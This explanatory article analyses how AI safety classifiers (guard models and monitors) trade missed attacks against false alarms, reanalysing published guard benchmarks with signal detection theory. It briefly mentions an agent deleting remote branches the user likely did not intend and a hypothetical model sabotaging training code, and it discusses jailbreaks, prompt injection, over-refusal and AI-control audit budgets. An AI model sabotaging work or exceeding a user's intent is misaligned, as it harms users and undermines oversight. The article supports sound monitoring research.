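# Monitor capability and the two errors of safety classifiers

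## The two errors and how a better classifier can reduce them

A safety classifier is a program that sorts what passes through an AI system into safe and unsafe. Developers place classifiers around chatbots to stop people from getting dangerous help, and around AI agents (models that run commands, send email or edit files on a user's behalf) to stop harmful actions. Many of these classifiers are themselves language models. A classifier can err either by letting something harmful through or by flagging something harmless.

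As language models become more capable, the classifiers that developers build on them should make fewer errors. It is less clear which of the two error rates will fall. Anyone who does not trust the most capable model enough to use it as a classifier has to use a weaker one, and needs to know whether that will lead to more missed attacks or more wasted reviews.

### Guard models, monitors and trusted monitors

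A guard model classifies a prompt, a response or an agent's action as safe or unsafe. Meta's Llama Guard and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard are widely used examples. A bank might use a guard model to check each customer message against a written policy and pass only the messages that comply to its customer-service chatbot. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) point out in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* that guard models are often limited to the list of harms their developers had in mind. The guard models they tested had no category for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or an email that an agent will read.

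A monitor is a model, or a probe on a model's internal activations, that reads another model's behaviour and scores how suspicious it is. Guard models are one kind of monitor. Claude Code, the coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, uses one in its newer "auto mode". By default, the agent used to ask for approval before it ran a command. In auto mode, a second model reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed commands and decides which commands to block. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a user who asked the agent to "clean up old branches". The agent then issued a command to delete branches on the remote server, which the user may not have meant to touch. Auto mode is meant to block actions like this.

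A trusted monitor is one that its users are confident is not working against them, and it is usually a weaker model. For example, a company might let its newest model write code for the company's training systems but worry that the model will sabotage the work. If the worry is justified, a second copy of the same model would be a poor monitor. The company may prefer to have the logs read by an older model that it believes is incapable of planning sabotage, even though the older model will understand less of them.

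### Misses, false alarms and thresholds

A miss, or false negative, is a harmful item that the classifier passes as safe. The miss rate is the share of harmful items that the classifier passes. A false alarm, or false positive, is a harmless item that the classifier flags as unsafe, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless items that it flags. A false-alarm rate of 1% means that the classifier flags one in every hundred harmless items. It does not measure the share of the classifier's flags that are mistaken.

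When a false alarm blocks a harmless request, the user experiences it as over-refusal. For example, a crude classifier may flag a question about how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a program, because it contains the word "kill". If the monitor only alerts human reviewers, the user notices nothing, but the reviewers lose time checking the request.

Most classifiers give each item a score and flag it if the score is above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful items but also flags more harmless ones, and raising it does the reverse. Each threshold therefore produces a miss rate and a false alarm rate, which together are the classifier's operating point.

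Anthropic's figures for auto mode give two operating points for one model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. In a fast check, the model answers yes or no without reasoning and is told to err on the side of blocking. This check flagged 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. When Anthropic added a slower check, in which the same model reasons about whatever the fast check flagged, the false-alarm rate fell to 0.4% and the miss rate rose to 17%. The false-alarm rates come from 10,000 real commands, but the miss rates come from only 52 real dangerous actions, so 17% is about nine of them.

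Finer scores give a user more operating points to choose from. A guard that outputs only "safe" or "unsafe" has one. A monitor that gives whole-number ratings from 1 to 10 allows nine thresholds between neighbouring ratings. Pramod and colleagues use a scale of this kind and average several ratings of the same item, which produces scores between the whole numbers.

Researchers often report AUROC to compare classifiers without choosing a threshold. AUROC is the area under the curve that plots the catch rate against the false-alarm rate at every threshold. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen harmful item scores above a randomly chosen harmless one. A classifier that guesses at random has an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect one has an AUROC of 1.

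### What "more capable" can mean

Studies that compare weak and strong classifiers differ in what they vary. Some vary the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. *RealGuard* (2026), for instance, presents a guard model in three sizes (1, 3 and 8 billion parameters) and compares each with a guard of the same size that reasons differently.

Others hold the model fixed and let it reason longer before each verdict. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found that a weak monitor detected more about a strong agent's behaviour when they gave it more computation per verdict. The benefit grew faster when the monitor could also read the agent's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it acts.

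A third group of studies compares a newer model with an older one, but the two usually differ in size, training data and training method all at once. Developers can also improve a classifier by changing only its training data or by giving it more context. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the company strengthened its classifier mainly by adding context, such as whether a code repository is public, after Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, attacked auto mode in a two-week exercise. The miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic published no false-alarm rates alongside those figures, so some of the drop could reflect a stricter threshold.

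A model can have one of these kinds of capability without the others, and none guarantees a better classifier. In the *RealGuard* comparison, Llama Guard 4, which has 12 billion parameters, scored slightly below its smaller predecessor, Llama Guard 3, at classifying both requests and responses.

### A model with two bell curves

Signal detection theory, which psychologists have used since the 1950s to study perception and memory, gives a simple account of how the two errors relate. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) describes how the theory helped explain disagreements between radiologists. In 1949 the president of a radiologists' society noted that different radiologists classified the same X-ray differently. Part of the explanation was that they had different thresholds for calling an image positive, so two radiologists could disagree even if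 they saw the evidence equally well.

The simplest version of the theory assumes that the scores of harmless items follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The scores of harmful items follow a second bell curve with the same width and a higher average. The separation, written d′, is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. At a separation of 0, the curves coincide and the classifier does no better than chance. As the separation grows, the curves overlap less.

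The miss rate then follows from the false-alarm rate. Let α be the false-alarm rate that the user will accept. Let Φ(x) be the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x, and let z(p) be the score below which a share p of it lies. To flag only a share α of harmless items, the user must put the threshold at z(1 − α). The classifier misses every harmful item that scores below this point. Since harmful scores centre on d′, the share it misses is

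miss rate = Φ(z(1 − α) − d′)

If α is 1%, the threshold has to sit above 99% of harmless scores, which puts it at 2.33. With a separation of 2, the average harmful item scores 0.33 below the threshold, and the classifier misses 63% of harmful items. The table below shows the same calculation for other separations. Its last column gives the error rate when the threshold is midway between the two averages, where the two error rates are equal.

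| Separation (d′) | AUROC | Misses at 1% false alarms | Misses at 0.1% false alarms | Each error, threshold midway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.76 | 91% | 98% | 31% |
| 2 | 0.92 | 63% | 86% | 16% |
| 3 | 0.98 | 25% | 54% | 7% |
| 4 | 0.998 | 5% | 18% | 2% |

AUROC averages over all thresholds, including many that no one would use, so a monitor with an AUROC of 0.92 can still miss most attacks at a low false-alarm rate. Pramod and colleagues' best monitors reached an AUROC of 0.95 on attacks that split a harmful task into innocent-looking steps, and 0.99 on prompt injections. If their scores followed the two bell curves, those monitors would miss about 50% of the split-task attacks and 17% of the prompt injections at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

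The user can also hold the miss rate fixed and use the whole improvement to reduce false alarms. With misses held at 10%, the false-alarm rate is 61%, 24%, 4% and 0.3% for separations of 1, 2, 3 and 4. The choice of threshold determines how much greater separation reduces each error.

We can also use the formula to compute the separation from any operating point, as z(1 − miss rate) − z(false-alarm rate). For the two operating points of auto mode, this gives about 2.9 for the fast check alone and about 3.6 with reasoning added. Reasoning seems to have improved the separation, although the miss rate rose from 6.6% to 17% as the design as a whole moved towards fewer false alarms. If Anthropic had instead raised the threshold of the fast check until false alarms fell to 0.4%, the model predicts a miss rate of around 41%. These separations are rough because the miss rates are based on only 52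 dangerous actions.

The assumption of equal widths is the weakest part of the model, and Stanislaw and Todorov call it particularly suspect. Testing it requires graded scores, because the pair of rates from a single operating point always fits some value of d′. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, tested it on three small language models over 168,000 trials. The models answered factual questions, and the score was the probability that a model gave to its own answer. The scores of correct answers, which correspond to the signal, spread more widely than those of wrong answers in every condition. The ratio of the wrong-answer spread to the correct-answer spread, estimated from the slope of a transformed curve, was between 0.52 and 0.84.

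Safety scores may behave the same way, though this does not establish it, because harmful items range from blatant to carefully disguised. If harmful scores spread twice as widely as harmless ones, then at a distance of 4 between the averages (in units of the harmless spread) and 1% false alarms, the classifier misses 20% of harmful items rather than 5%. Some disguised attacks still score below the threshold even when the average attack is easy to spot. The figures in the table therefore show the general shape of the trade-off but do not reliably predict the error rates of any particular monitor.

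### The same improvement can reduce either error

Many users keep the old threshold when they replace a model with a better one, so the improvement may reduce only one of the two errors.

Suppose the threshold is 2, harmless scores centre on 0 and harmful scores centre on 2. The classifier flags 2.3% of harmless items and misses 50% of harmful ones. Now suppose a new model recognises disguised harmful requests, such as a request for a weapon recipe presented as fiction. The average harmful score rises from 2 to 3, so misses fall from 50% to 16%, while false alarms stay at 2.3%.

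Another new model might be no better at detecting disguised attacks but much better at recognizing harmless requests, such as a request to kill a Python process. The average score of harmless requests falls from 0 to −1, while the average for harmful requests stays at 2. False alarms fall from 2.3% to 0.1%, but the classifier still misses half of all attacks.

Both new models have a separation of 3 and the same AUROC. Lowering the second model's threshold from 2 to 1 returns its false-alarm rate to 2.3% and cuts its miss rate to 16%, the same as the first model's rates. The models differ only in where their scores fall relative to the old threshold.

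One error can even get worse when a classifier improves. If the harmless average rises to 0.5 and the harmful average to 3.5, the separation is again 3, so this model is also better than the one it replaces. With the threshold still at 2, misses fall from 50% to 7%, but false alarms rise from 2.3% to 7%. Users would rightly complain about over-refusal, even though the model distinguishes harmful from harmless better than before.

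There is evidence that real models differ in both separation and threshold. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, applied the equal-width model to 13 language models that received safe and unsafe requests. They counted refusing an unsafe request as a catch and refusing a safe one as a false alarm. The choice of language model had a very large effect on separation and an equally large effect on the threshold, which reflects a model's general willingness to refuse.

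The system prompt, the standing instructions a developer puts before the conversation, mostly moved the threshold. As the researchers made the safety instructions more explicit and added a rule for doubtful cases, the models became more willing to refuse, but the average separation barely changed, from 2.36 to 2.41. Under the formulas, the averages imply that misses fell from about 25% to 20% and false alarms rose from about 4.6% to 5.8%. A developer who saw only the miss rate would have thought the models had become better at recognising harm.

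The study measured refusals by general-purpose models, which is a different job from a dedicated guard's. Gupta and Tanwisuth also tested the three most advanced models on only 28 to 30 requests each, compared with 850 for the other ten, so the two groups' separations are hard to compare. The effect on the threshold is better supported, because the researchers compared each model with itself on the same requests.

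### Three rules for comparing classifiers

It follows that "which error falls?" has no answer until someone states how the classifiers are to be compared. The literature uses three rules.

When researchers compare classifiers by their default verdicts, they take each classifier's own answer, safe or unsafe, and count the errors. Most users use guard models this way, so the results describe what they will experience. But each developer has already set a threshold, through the mix of training examples or the wording of the prompt, so the results reflect both that choice and the model's ability. If a developer has had many complaints about over-refusal, the next release may well produce fewer false alarms only because the threshold has changed, even if the model is no better at telling safe content from unsafe.

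Guan and colleagues tested monitors on misbehaving agents and used the monitors' default verdicts. The monitors caught most of the misbehaviour in most settings, and their low overall scores came mainly from false alarms. The researchers note that others commonly adjust monitors to a set false-alarm rate on ordinary traffic, but left that step to later work. They expected their monitors to raise fewer false alarms on such traffic than in the tests.

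With a fixed threshold, researchers apply the same numerical cut-off, such as a 50% probability of harm, to every classifier. This can make the comparison unfair, because a score of 0.5 can mean different things from different models. The scores are comparable only if the classifiers are well calibrated, meaning that their stated confidence matches how often they are right. A fixed threshold is still useful for testing what happens when an operator swaps the model and changes nothing else.

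The remaining rule is to fix the false-alarm rate. Researchers set a separate threshold for each classifier so that all of them flag the same share of harmless items, and then compare the misses. Pramod and colleagues use this rule with a ceiling of 10%. They take it from research on AI control, which studies how to use AI models safely even if the models are working against their users. The ceiling represents an audit budget, the share of harmless traffic that reviewers have the capacity to check.

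Under this last rule, the researchers fix the false alarm rate in advance, so a better classifier can improve only by reducing misses, and the useful measure is how far misses fall. This is the comparison that matters for an organisation with a fixed number of reviewers, because the organisation will set its own threshold anyway.

### Why rare attacks change the picture

Audit budgets are often far below 10%, because attacks are rare. Suppose an agent takes 100,000 actions in a week, ten of them harmful, and a monitor catches nine of the ten. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the monitor also flags about 1,000 harmless actions, so fewer than 1% of its flags are real. At 0.1%, there are about 100 false alarms, and roughly one flag in twelve is real. The false-alarm rate has to fall to 0.01% before nearly half of the flags are real. Catching the tenth harmful action would hardly change these proportions.

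The classifier's precision is the share of its flags that are real. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) makes the same argument about software that monitors computer systems for break-ins. Axelsson found that, on reasonable assumptions about how rare break-ins are, the false-alarm rate is the limiting factor for such software. A high false-alarm rate can also cause misses, because a tired reviewer who has seen 1,000 false alarms may dismiss a real one.

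Benchmarks hide this problem because their designers include many harmful items in order to have something to measure. Some common scores change with the share of harmful items even when the classifier stays the same. Precision does, as the example shows, and so does accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right. A monitor that never flagged anything would be 99.99% accurate on the week's traffic above.

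F1, the usual score in papers on guard models, is the harmonic mean of precision and the catch rate, so it is low if either is low. Its weakness is that it depends on how common harmful items are. Guan and colleagues illustrate this with a monitor that catches 99% of harmful items and passes 99% of harmless ones. When half the items are harmful, its F1 is 0.99. When one in 100 is harmful, half of its flags are false and its F1 drops to 0.66. At one in 10,000, its F1 is 0.02. F1 can also be misleadingly high. A useless monitor that flags everything scores 0.95 on a test set where 90% of items are harmful.

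As a remedy, Guan and colleagues multiply the catch rate by the share of harmless items that the monitor lets through. In their example the product is 0.98, no matter how rare harmful items are. This score is better for comparing results across test sets with different shares of harmful items, but like F1, it merges the two errors into one number.

Because F1 combines the two errors into one score, it is hard to tell from F1 which error fell. On a test set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless items, a guard that misses 5% of the harmful items and raises false alarms on 16% of the harmless ones has an F1 of 0.90. So does a guard that misses 15% and raises false alarms on 4%. *RealGuard* reports that its guard beats its rival by 1.21, 1.76 and 0.96 points of F1 at the three sizes. Those gains could come from fewer misses or from fewer false alarms, and one of the two errors could even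 have risen.

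## Benchmark comparisons of small and large guard models

Most published comparisons of guard models use default verdicts. They disagree about whether larger guards are better, partly because many rank guards by a single score that combines the two errors. Where we can calculate both error rates for two sizes of the same guard, the larger one usually raises fewer false alarms but often misses more harmful items because its threshold is higher.

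### The claim that smaller guards do better

*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten published guards on 1,445 prompts. The 935 harmful prompts consisted of 700 jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's safety rules) from public collections, 100 plainly harmful requests and 135 prompts that Young wrote for the study. Most of the 510 harmless prompts came from ordinary conversations with a chatbot.

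Two guards, Meta's Llama Guard 3 and Google's ShieldGemma, came in two sizes. In both, the smaller version was more accurate, which Young called "inverse scaling". The table gives the two error rates behind the accuracy figures, and its last column gives the separation, calculated from those rates with the two-bell-curve model.

| Guard | Misses | False alarms | Accuracy | Separation (d′) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
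| Llama Guard 3, 1B | 42.4% | 35.9% | 59.9% | 0.55 |
| Llama Guard 3, 8B | 78.2% | 2.7% | 48.4% | 1.15 |
| ShieldGemma, 2B | 55.1% | 5.7% | 62.4% | 1.45 |
| ShieldGemma, 9B | 67.8% | 4.1% | 54.7% | 1.28 |

Separation, z(1 − miss rate) − z(false-alarm rate), measures how well a guard tells harmful prompts from harmless ones. It is z(0.576) − z(0.359) = 0.19 + 0.36 = 0.55 for Llama Guard 3 1B and z(0.218) − z(0.027) = −0.78 + 1.93 = 1.15 for the 8B version. The larger guard is about twice as good by this measure, but its threshold is much higher, so it flags only 21.8% of harmful prompts and 2.7% of harmless ones.

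Comparing the two guards at the same false-alarm rate shows how much the threshold matters. If an operator lowered the 8B version's threshold until it flagged 35.9% of harmless prompts, as the 1B version does, the model predicts that it would miss about 22% of harmful prompts instead of 78%. The 1B version misses 42% at that rate. If the operator instead raised the 1B version's threshold until it flagged 2.7% of harmless prompts, as the 8B version does, it would miss about 92% of harmful ones.

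Accuracy doesn't show this because 65% of Young's prompts are harmful, which raises the accuracy of guards that flag a lot. A program that flagged all 1,445 prompts would be 64.7% accurate, better than seven of the ten guards. If one prompt in ten were harmful, the same error rates would make the 8B version of Llama Guard 3 about 90% accurate and the 1B version 63%. The 8B version is more accurate whenever fewer than about 48% of the prompts are harmful.

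For ShieldGemma, however, the larger version has the lower separation. This drop of 0.17 could easily be chance, since its standard error is about 0.15 and the two false-alarm rates come from only about 29 and 21 flagged prompts. The rise for Llama Guard 3 is about four times its standard error.

The Llama Guard result should also be read with caution, partly because it assumes that the bell curves for harmful and harmless scores have the same width. This assumption matters more when two guards have very different thresholds. If harmful scores spread more than about 1.6 times as widely as harmless ones, the 8B version's lead disappears. This is possible, since Cacioli's study of factual questions found ratios between about 1.2 and 1.9.

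The other reason is that some of the errors may be unreadable outputs rather than wrong verdicts. Young used a program to sort each guard's output into "refuse" or "allow", and the program sometimes failed to do so. The accuracy table implies that Granite Guardian 3.2, a 5B guard from IBM, was wrong on 50.1% of harmful prompts, but Young reports in the text that it allowed 12.5% of them. Unreadable outputs probably account for most of the difference. Young found that this guard sometimes answered the prompt instead of classifying it, in one case by writing a fake news article. If Llama Guard 3 1B also produced many unreadable outputs, its low separation is partly due to problems with the output format.

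Young also suggests that smaller guards may cope better with unfamiliar attacks. Accuracy fell on the newly written prompts for all the guards compared, by 57 points for Alibaba's Qwen3Guard 8B but by only 6.5 points for Granite Guardian 3.2 5B and 9.9 points for Llama Guard 3 1B. However, a guard that guessed at random would show no drop, and these two had little accuracy to lose because their separations, about 0.40 and 0.55, are the lowest of the ten.

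### The same families on other tests

Size has the opposite effect in *TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which tested 18 guards on 1,993 prompts in English and Chinese. It also tested them on 5,000 responses to these prompts from models that reason before they answer, with the guards judging the reasoning and the final response separately. Three large language models labelled each item by majority vote. The table shows the F1 scores of the five families that come in more than one size.

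| Family | Sizes | Prompts | Reasoning | Final responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 1B → 8B | 48.4 → 73.1 | 52.9 → 63.1 | 51.0 → 66.0 |
| ShieldGemma | 2B → 9B | 49.4 → 60.5 | 53.9 → 59.0 | 50.4 → 57.9 |
| PolyGuard | 0.5B → 8B | 83.5 → 91.2 | 65.9 → 82.6 | 68.7 → 84.2 |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.6B → 8B | 85.5 → 88.4 | 71.8 → 75.7 | 81.5 → 83.6 |
| YuFeng-XGuard | 0.6B → 8B | 88.2 → 88.3 | 76.6 → 84.3 | 81.7 → 86.1 |

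The larger guard scores higher in every cell. YuFeng-XGuard, another Alibaba guard, barely improves on prompts and gains mostly on reasoning, which is longer and less orderly than prompts. PolyGuard, a multilingual guard from Carnegie Mellon University and the research institute Ai2, also gains much more on reasoning.

Wu and colleagues plot both error rates for every guard but give the numbers for only two, each the larger model in its family. PolyGuard 8B missed 9.6% of harmful prompts and flagged 9.1% of harmless ones, a separation of about 2.6. YuFeng-XGuard 8B missed 13.7% of harmful reasoning and flagged 15.8% of harmless reasoning, a separation of about 2.1. Without the same figures for the smaller versions, we cannot tell how much each error rate contributed to the improvement.

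The researchers describe which way each guard errs. In TRACE, both sizes of ShieldGemma had far more false alarms than missed attacks. In Young's test, ShieldGemma erred in the opposite direction, flagging about one harmless prompt in twenty and missing more than half of the harmful ones.

The TRACE scores for ShieldGemma look unreliable. Wu and colleagues report that its catch rate was much higher than its precision. F1 always lies between the two, so the 2B version's precision on prompts must be below 49%. But more than half of the prompts were harmful, so flagging prompts at random would have given a precision above 50%. On prompts disguised with ciphers or other encodings, the 2B and 9B versions have identical scores in every column, as they would if both flagged everything. The rise in scores from 2B to 9B is therefore weak evidence about the effect of size.

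Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) came closer to Young's conclusion in *POLY-GUARD*, a benchmark unrelated to the PolyGuard model. They collected safety rules from more than 150 policy documents in eight fields, including finance, law and social media, and had language models write requests that break each rule. They then made a harmless counterpart of each harmful request by changing its purpose but keeping the sensitive subject, which makes the harmless requests much harder to classify than ordinary conversation.

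Llama Guard 3's average F1 across the fields was 0.485 at 1B parameters and 0.423 at 8B. Granite Guardian's was 0.774 at 3B and 0.749 at 5B. Kang and colleagues concluded that scale alone does not guarantee better moderation.

Because half of the items are harmful, we can recover the false-alarm rates from the published scores. If c is the share of harmful items that the guard catches and a is its false-alarm rate, then F1 = 2c / (1 + c + a), so

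a = 2c / F1 − 1 − c

On messaging posts, Llama Guard 3 1B has an F1 of 0.467. It catches 44.1% of harmful posts and, according to the formula, flags 44.8% of harmless ones, so its separation is about zero. The pattern is the same across all twelve subsets of the benchmark, with averages of 48% of harmful items caught and 49% of harmless items flagged.

The 8B version catches 49% of harmful messaging posts and flags only 12% of harmless ones, a separation of about 1.2. It has the lower average F1 because guessing scores fairly well on a balanced test set, where a guard that flags half of all items at random gets 0.5. The 8B version does worse on the law subset, where the formula gives a catch rate of 49% and a false-alarm rate of 73%, which is worse than chance. It seems to react to the mention of a crime, and many of the harmless requests mention one.

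Granite Guardian shows the trade-off more clearly. On average, the 3B version catches 82% of harmful items and flags 33% of harmless ones, while the 5B version catches 70% and flags 17%. The 5B version has fewer false alarms and more misses in all twelve subsets. The averages correspond to separations of about 1.36 for the 3B version and 1.47 for the 5B, a gap small enough that slightly unequal curves could explain it. Most of the difference between the two versions therefore comes from their thresholds. These rates are approximate because some of the published scores are averages over smaller groups.

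ShieldGemma is again the exception. The 2B version flagged almost nothing and caught only 2.6% of harmful messaging posts. The 9B version caught 30% of harmful posts and raised false alarms on about 23% of harmless ones. The larger guard therefore had fewer misses but more false alarms, although neither version was much better than chance.

Kang and colleagues also tested successive versions of Llama Guard, which differ in training as well as size. On messaging posts, the catch rate rose from 23% for the original to 36% for version 2, 49% for version 3 (8B) and 55% for version 4. The false-alarm rates, calculated with the same formula, were about 15%, 10%, 12% and 22%, so version 4 had the highest false-alarm rate as well as the highest catch rate.

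Qwen (2025), the Alibaba team that built Qwen3Guard, published results for its 0.6B, 4B and 8B versions. The main tables give only F1, but two of the test sets, HarmBench and SimpleSafetyTests, contain only harmful prompts. False alarms are impossible on these sets, so F1 depends only on misses, and the miss rate is 1 − F1 / (2 − F1). In the stricter of its two modes, the guard missed 2.6% of HarmBench prompts at 0.6B and none at 4B and 8B. On SimpleSafetyTests it missed 2%, 1% and 1%. Even the smallest version catches nearly everything on these sets, so the larger ones have little room to improve.

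The tables do not allow the same calculation for false alarms, but they do show that size matters more on multilingual prompts than on English ones. Between the 0.6B and 8B models, average F1 rose only from 88.1 to 90.0 on English prompts, but from 74.8 to 85.0 on a set of toxic prompts in about 40 languages. ShieldGemma follows the same pattern in Qwen's tests. From 9B to 27B, its English prompt average went from 70.4 to 70.0, while its multilingual average rose from 55.4 to 61.4. Together with the results on reasoning in TRACE, this suggests that a larger guard helps most when the text is hard to read and adds little on short, blunt requests in English.

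### Why the same guard can make opposite errors

The prompt template, the wording used to present an item and request a verdict, can greatly change a guard's results. Young tested five guards with seven templates each. ShieldGemma 2B's accuracy ranged from 48.6% to 69.3%. The 9B version scored 54.7% in the main test, which is inside that range, so a different template could have changed which size scored higher. Qwen3Guard 8B's accuracy varied by only one point.

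Guards also apply different policies. ShieldGemma's policy covers four kinds of harm: sexually explicit content, dangerous content, hate, and harassment. Qwen3Guard's policy has a separate category for jailbreak attempts, which suits it to Young's test, where three quarters of the harmful prompts are jailbreaks. Llama Guard 3 8B missed 78% of Young's harmful prompts but only about 2% of HarmBench prompts in Qwen's tests. Some of Young's prompts fall outside what most guards are meant to detect. In one, a customer who has missed the return deadline says a grandmother has just died and asks for a refund. Young counts a guard that lets this through as having missed an attack.

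Differences in policy also affect the results of *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* (Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026), which tested 14 guards on 79,331 prompts and concluded that "larger is not safer". The paper tested only one size from each family, so its correlation between size and catch rate (0.21, not statistically significant) was calculated across different developers' products. Llama Guard 4 caught 81% of prompts about violence but only 12% of those containing profanity, probably because its developers never meant it to block swearing. The paper suggests instead that it relies on keywords, but profanity would be the easiest category for a keyword filter to catch.

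The study mainly contrasts Qwen3Guard 4B, which caught 84% of harmful prompts, with gpt-oss-safeguard 20B, an OpenAI guard, which caught 25%. The published precision implies that Qwen3Guard flagged 46% of harmless prompts and gpt-oss-safeguard 7%. Their separations are 1.09 and 0.78, so the smaller guard was better on this test, but by much less than the catch rates suggest. The model predicts that gpt-oss-safeguard would catch about 75% at Qwen3Guard's false-alarm rate. Harsh and colleagues rank ShieldGemma 2B eleventh because it caught only 45%, but its separation of 1.07 is almost the same as Qwen3Guard's.

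A guard's measured error rates depend on how the prompts are labelled as well as on the guard itself. All the harmless prompts in this study came from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of text that an automatic tool had scored for toxicity from 0 to 1. Harsh and colleagues counted anything above 0.5 as harmful. When they moved the cut-off from 0.3 to 0.7, the share of harmful prompts that Qwen3Guard missed fell from 29% to 8% and its false-alarm rate rose from 25% to 58%, even though its verdicts were the same. The separation was about 1.2 at both cut-offs, so the change in labels replaced misses with false alarms.

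Evaluators face a similar choice in how to read the guard's output. Qwen3Guard can label an item "controversial" as well as safe or unsafe, and Harsh and colleagues counted controversial items as unsafe. If they had counted these as safe, the guard would have caught 47% of harmful prompts, flagged about 7% of harmless ones, and ranked tenth instead of first.

These two readings give two operating points for one guard on one test set, so we can check the assumption that harmful and harmless scores spread equally widely. The readings fit a model in which harmful scores spread about 1.3 times as widely as harmless ones. If the same ratio held in Young's data, Llama Guard 3 8B's lead over the 1B version would shrink but not disappear.

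Default verdicts therefore predict the errors of a guard installed unchanged only if the traffic and policy resemble those of the test. Judging whether a larger guard recognises harm better requires both error rates, and even then the estimate depends on the assumed shape of the curves.

Developers can move a guard's threshold by changing its training data. Qwen found that doubling the proportion of safe examples made a guard pass some borderline items it had previously flagged. Harsh and colleagues suspect that the developers of larger guards deliberately favour fewer false alarms. That would explain the results for Llama Guard 3 and Granite Guardian, but nobody has tested this explanation on these guards.

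### Much larger guards and general-purpose models

The guards above mostly have fewer than 15 billion parameters. OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) compares two larger ones, gpt-oss-safeguard 20B and 120B, which read a written policy and reason about whether an item breaks it. OpenAI's internal test gives the guard several policies at once and counts an item as correct only if the guard is right on all of them. The 120B version scored 46.3% and the 20B version 43.6%. On OpenAI's public moderation set, both had an F1 of 82.9%. On ToxicChat, a set of real queries to a chatbot, the 20B version had an F1 of 79.9% and the 120B version 79.3%.

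A sixfold increase in size thus made little difference, while training for the task made more. The general-purpose models from which OpenAI built the two guards scored 32.5% and 32.1% on the internal test, so the extra training added 11 to 14 points. GPT-5 with reasoning, a far more capable model overall, scored 43.2%, slightly below the 20B guard. OpenAI adds that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can do better still. The report doesn't give separate miss and false-alarm rates, so the two guards could differ on these despite their near-equal scores.

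In an earlier study, *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* (2025), researchers at the French AI safety centre CeSIA compared five commercial supervision systems with general-purpose models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3.5. They asked each general model simply to classify a prompt as harmful or benign. The general models did consistently better, by a large margin. The title refers to the observation that, in AI research, general methods which use more computation tend to overtake specialised ones.

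The specialised systems made both errors. Several detected the form of a jailbreak rather than the content of the request. They flagged a request for a hot chocolate recipe if it came inside a jailbreak template, and often passed a direct question about how to make a bomb. Two systems, LLM Guard and Prompt Guard, caught none of the direct requests in some of the most dangerous categories. Prompt Guard and similar tools were built to detect jailbreaks and injections, so the test partly measured them on a task they were not designed for.

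The benchmark, BELLS, ranks systems by a score that gives half its weight to false alarms on direct harmless prompts and a quarter each to catching direct and disguised attacks. It leaves out harmless requests inside jailbreak templates because the researchers considered them ambiguous, so the hot chocolate error does not affect a system's score. The researchers did not plot results against model size, and they did not know the size of most commercial systems. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* also notes that a general model's verdicts may reflect its developer's safety policy as well as its ability to detect misuse.

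In a trial on 100 prompts, the same researchers had three general models vote. Voting raised the catch rate to 94%, from 90% for the best single model, and only one of the three models had a lower false-alarm rate than the combined vote. A better detector can reduce both errors in this way, but 100 prompts are too few to measure the gain.

The researchers ran those tests in early 2025, and specialised guards have since caught up on part of the task. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) tested 33 systems from 17 developers and reported misses and false alarms separately. The best specialised guards and the best general models both caught 93% to 96% of plainly harmful requests and responses, with similarly few false alarms. The specialised guards were typically about five times faster.

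On jailbreaks, capable general models as a group still had a higher median catch rate on three of the four datasets and a lower median false-alarm rate. Greater capability seems to have reduced both errors here, so a difference in threshold cannot fully explain the results. The advantage did not extend to prompt injection, where the two best systems were dedicated detectors.

Waibl and colleagues also compared models within the same family. More capable models did not reliably catch more, but newer or larger ones had lower false-alarm rates. The results for Llama Guard 3 and Granite Guardian by size show the same pattern. The successive versions of Llama Guard in POLY-GUARD do not, since misses fell and the latest version had the most false alarms. Misses may not have fallen reliably in BELLS-O because its content-moderation sets contain only clear-cut cases. The best systems already catch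 almost all of the harmful ones, so a better model has little room to reduce misses. The researchers also excluded borderline requests, which are the most likely to cause over-refusal, so false alarms on real traffic may not fall by the same amount.

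## Controlled experiments with guards of different sizes

Published guards differ in policy, prompt and training as well as in size, so we can learn little about the effect of size alone from their default verdicts. An experimenter can remove some of these differences by giving many models the same items, prompt and threshold. In two such experiments, greater capability seemed to remove misses first and then false alarms, but much of that pattern depends on where the threshold is set.

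### Nineteen guards on the same agent actions

*Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* (Demirkiran and Ernstberger, 2026) introduces LinguaGuardBench, a benchmark that tests whether a guard's verdict changes when the user writes in another language. Each item is one step of an agent's work. The guard reads the user's request, the log of the agent's actions so far and the tool call the agent proposes next, such as sending an email, and decides whether to block the call. The researchers translated only the request. They also ran every guard on the original English, so the guards can be compared on identical items.

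The steps and their labels come from *ToolSafe*, in which Mou, Xue and colleagues (2026) recorded agents working in simulated banking, travel, Slack and office settings. Some tool outputs contained injected instructions, and a step is unsafe if the agent acts on one, usually through an ordinary tool. LinguaGuardBench uses 1,220 of these steps (352 unsafe and 868 safe) from 589 agent runs and only 58 different user requests.

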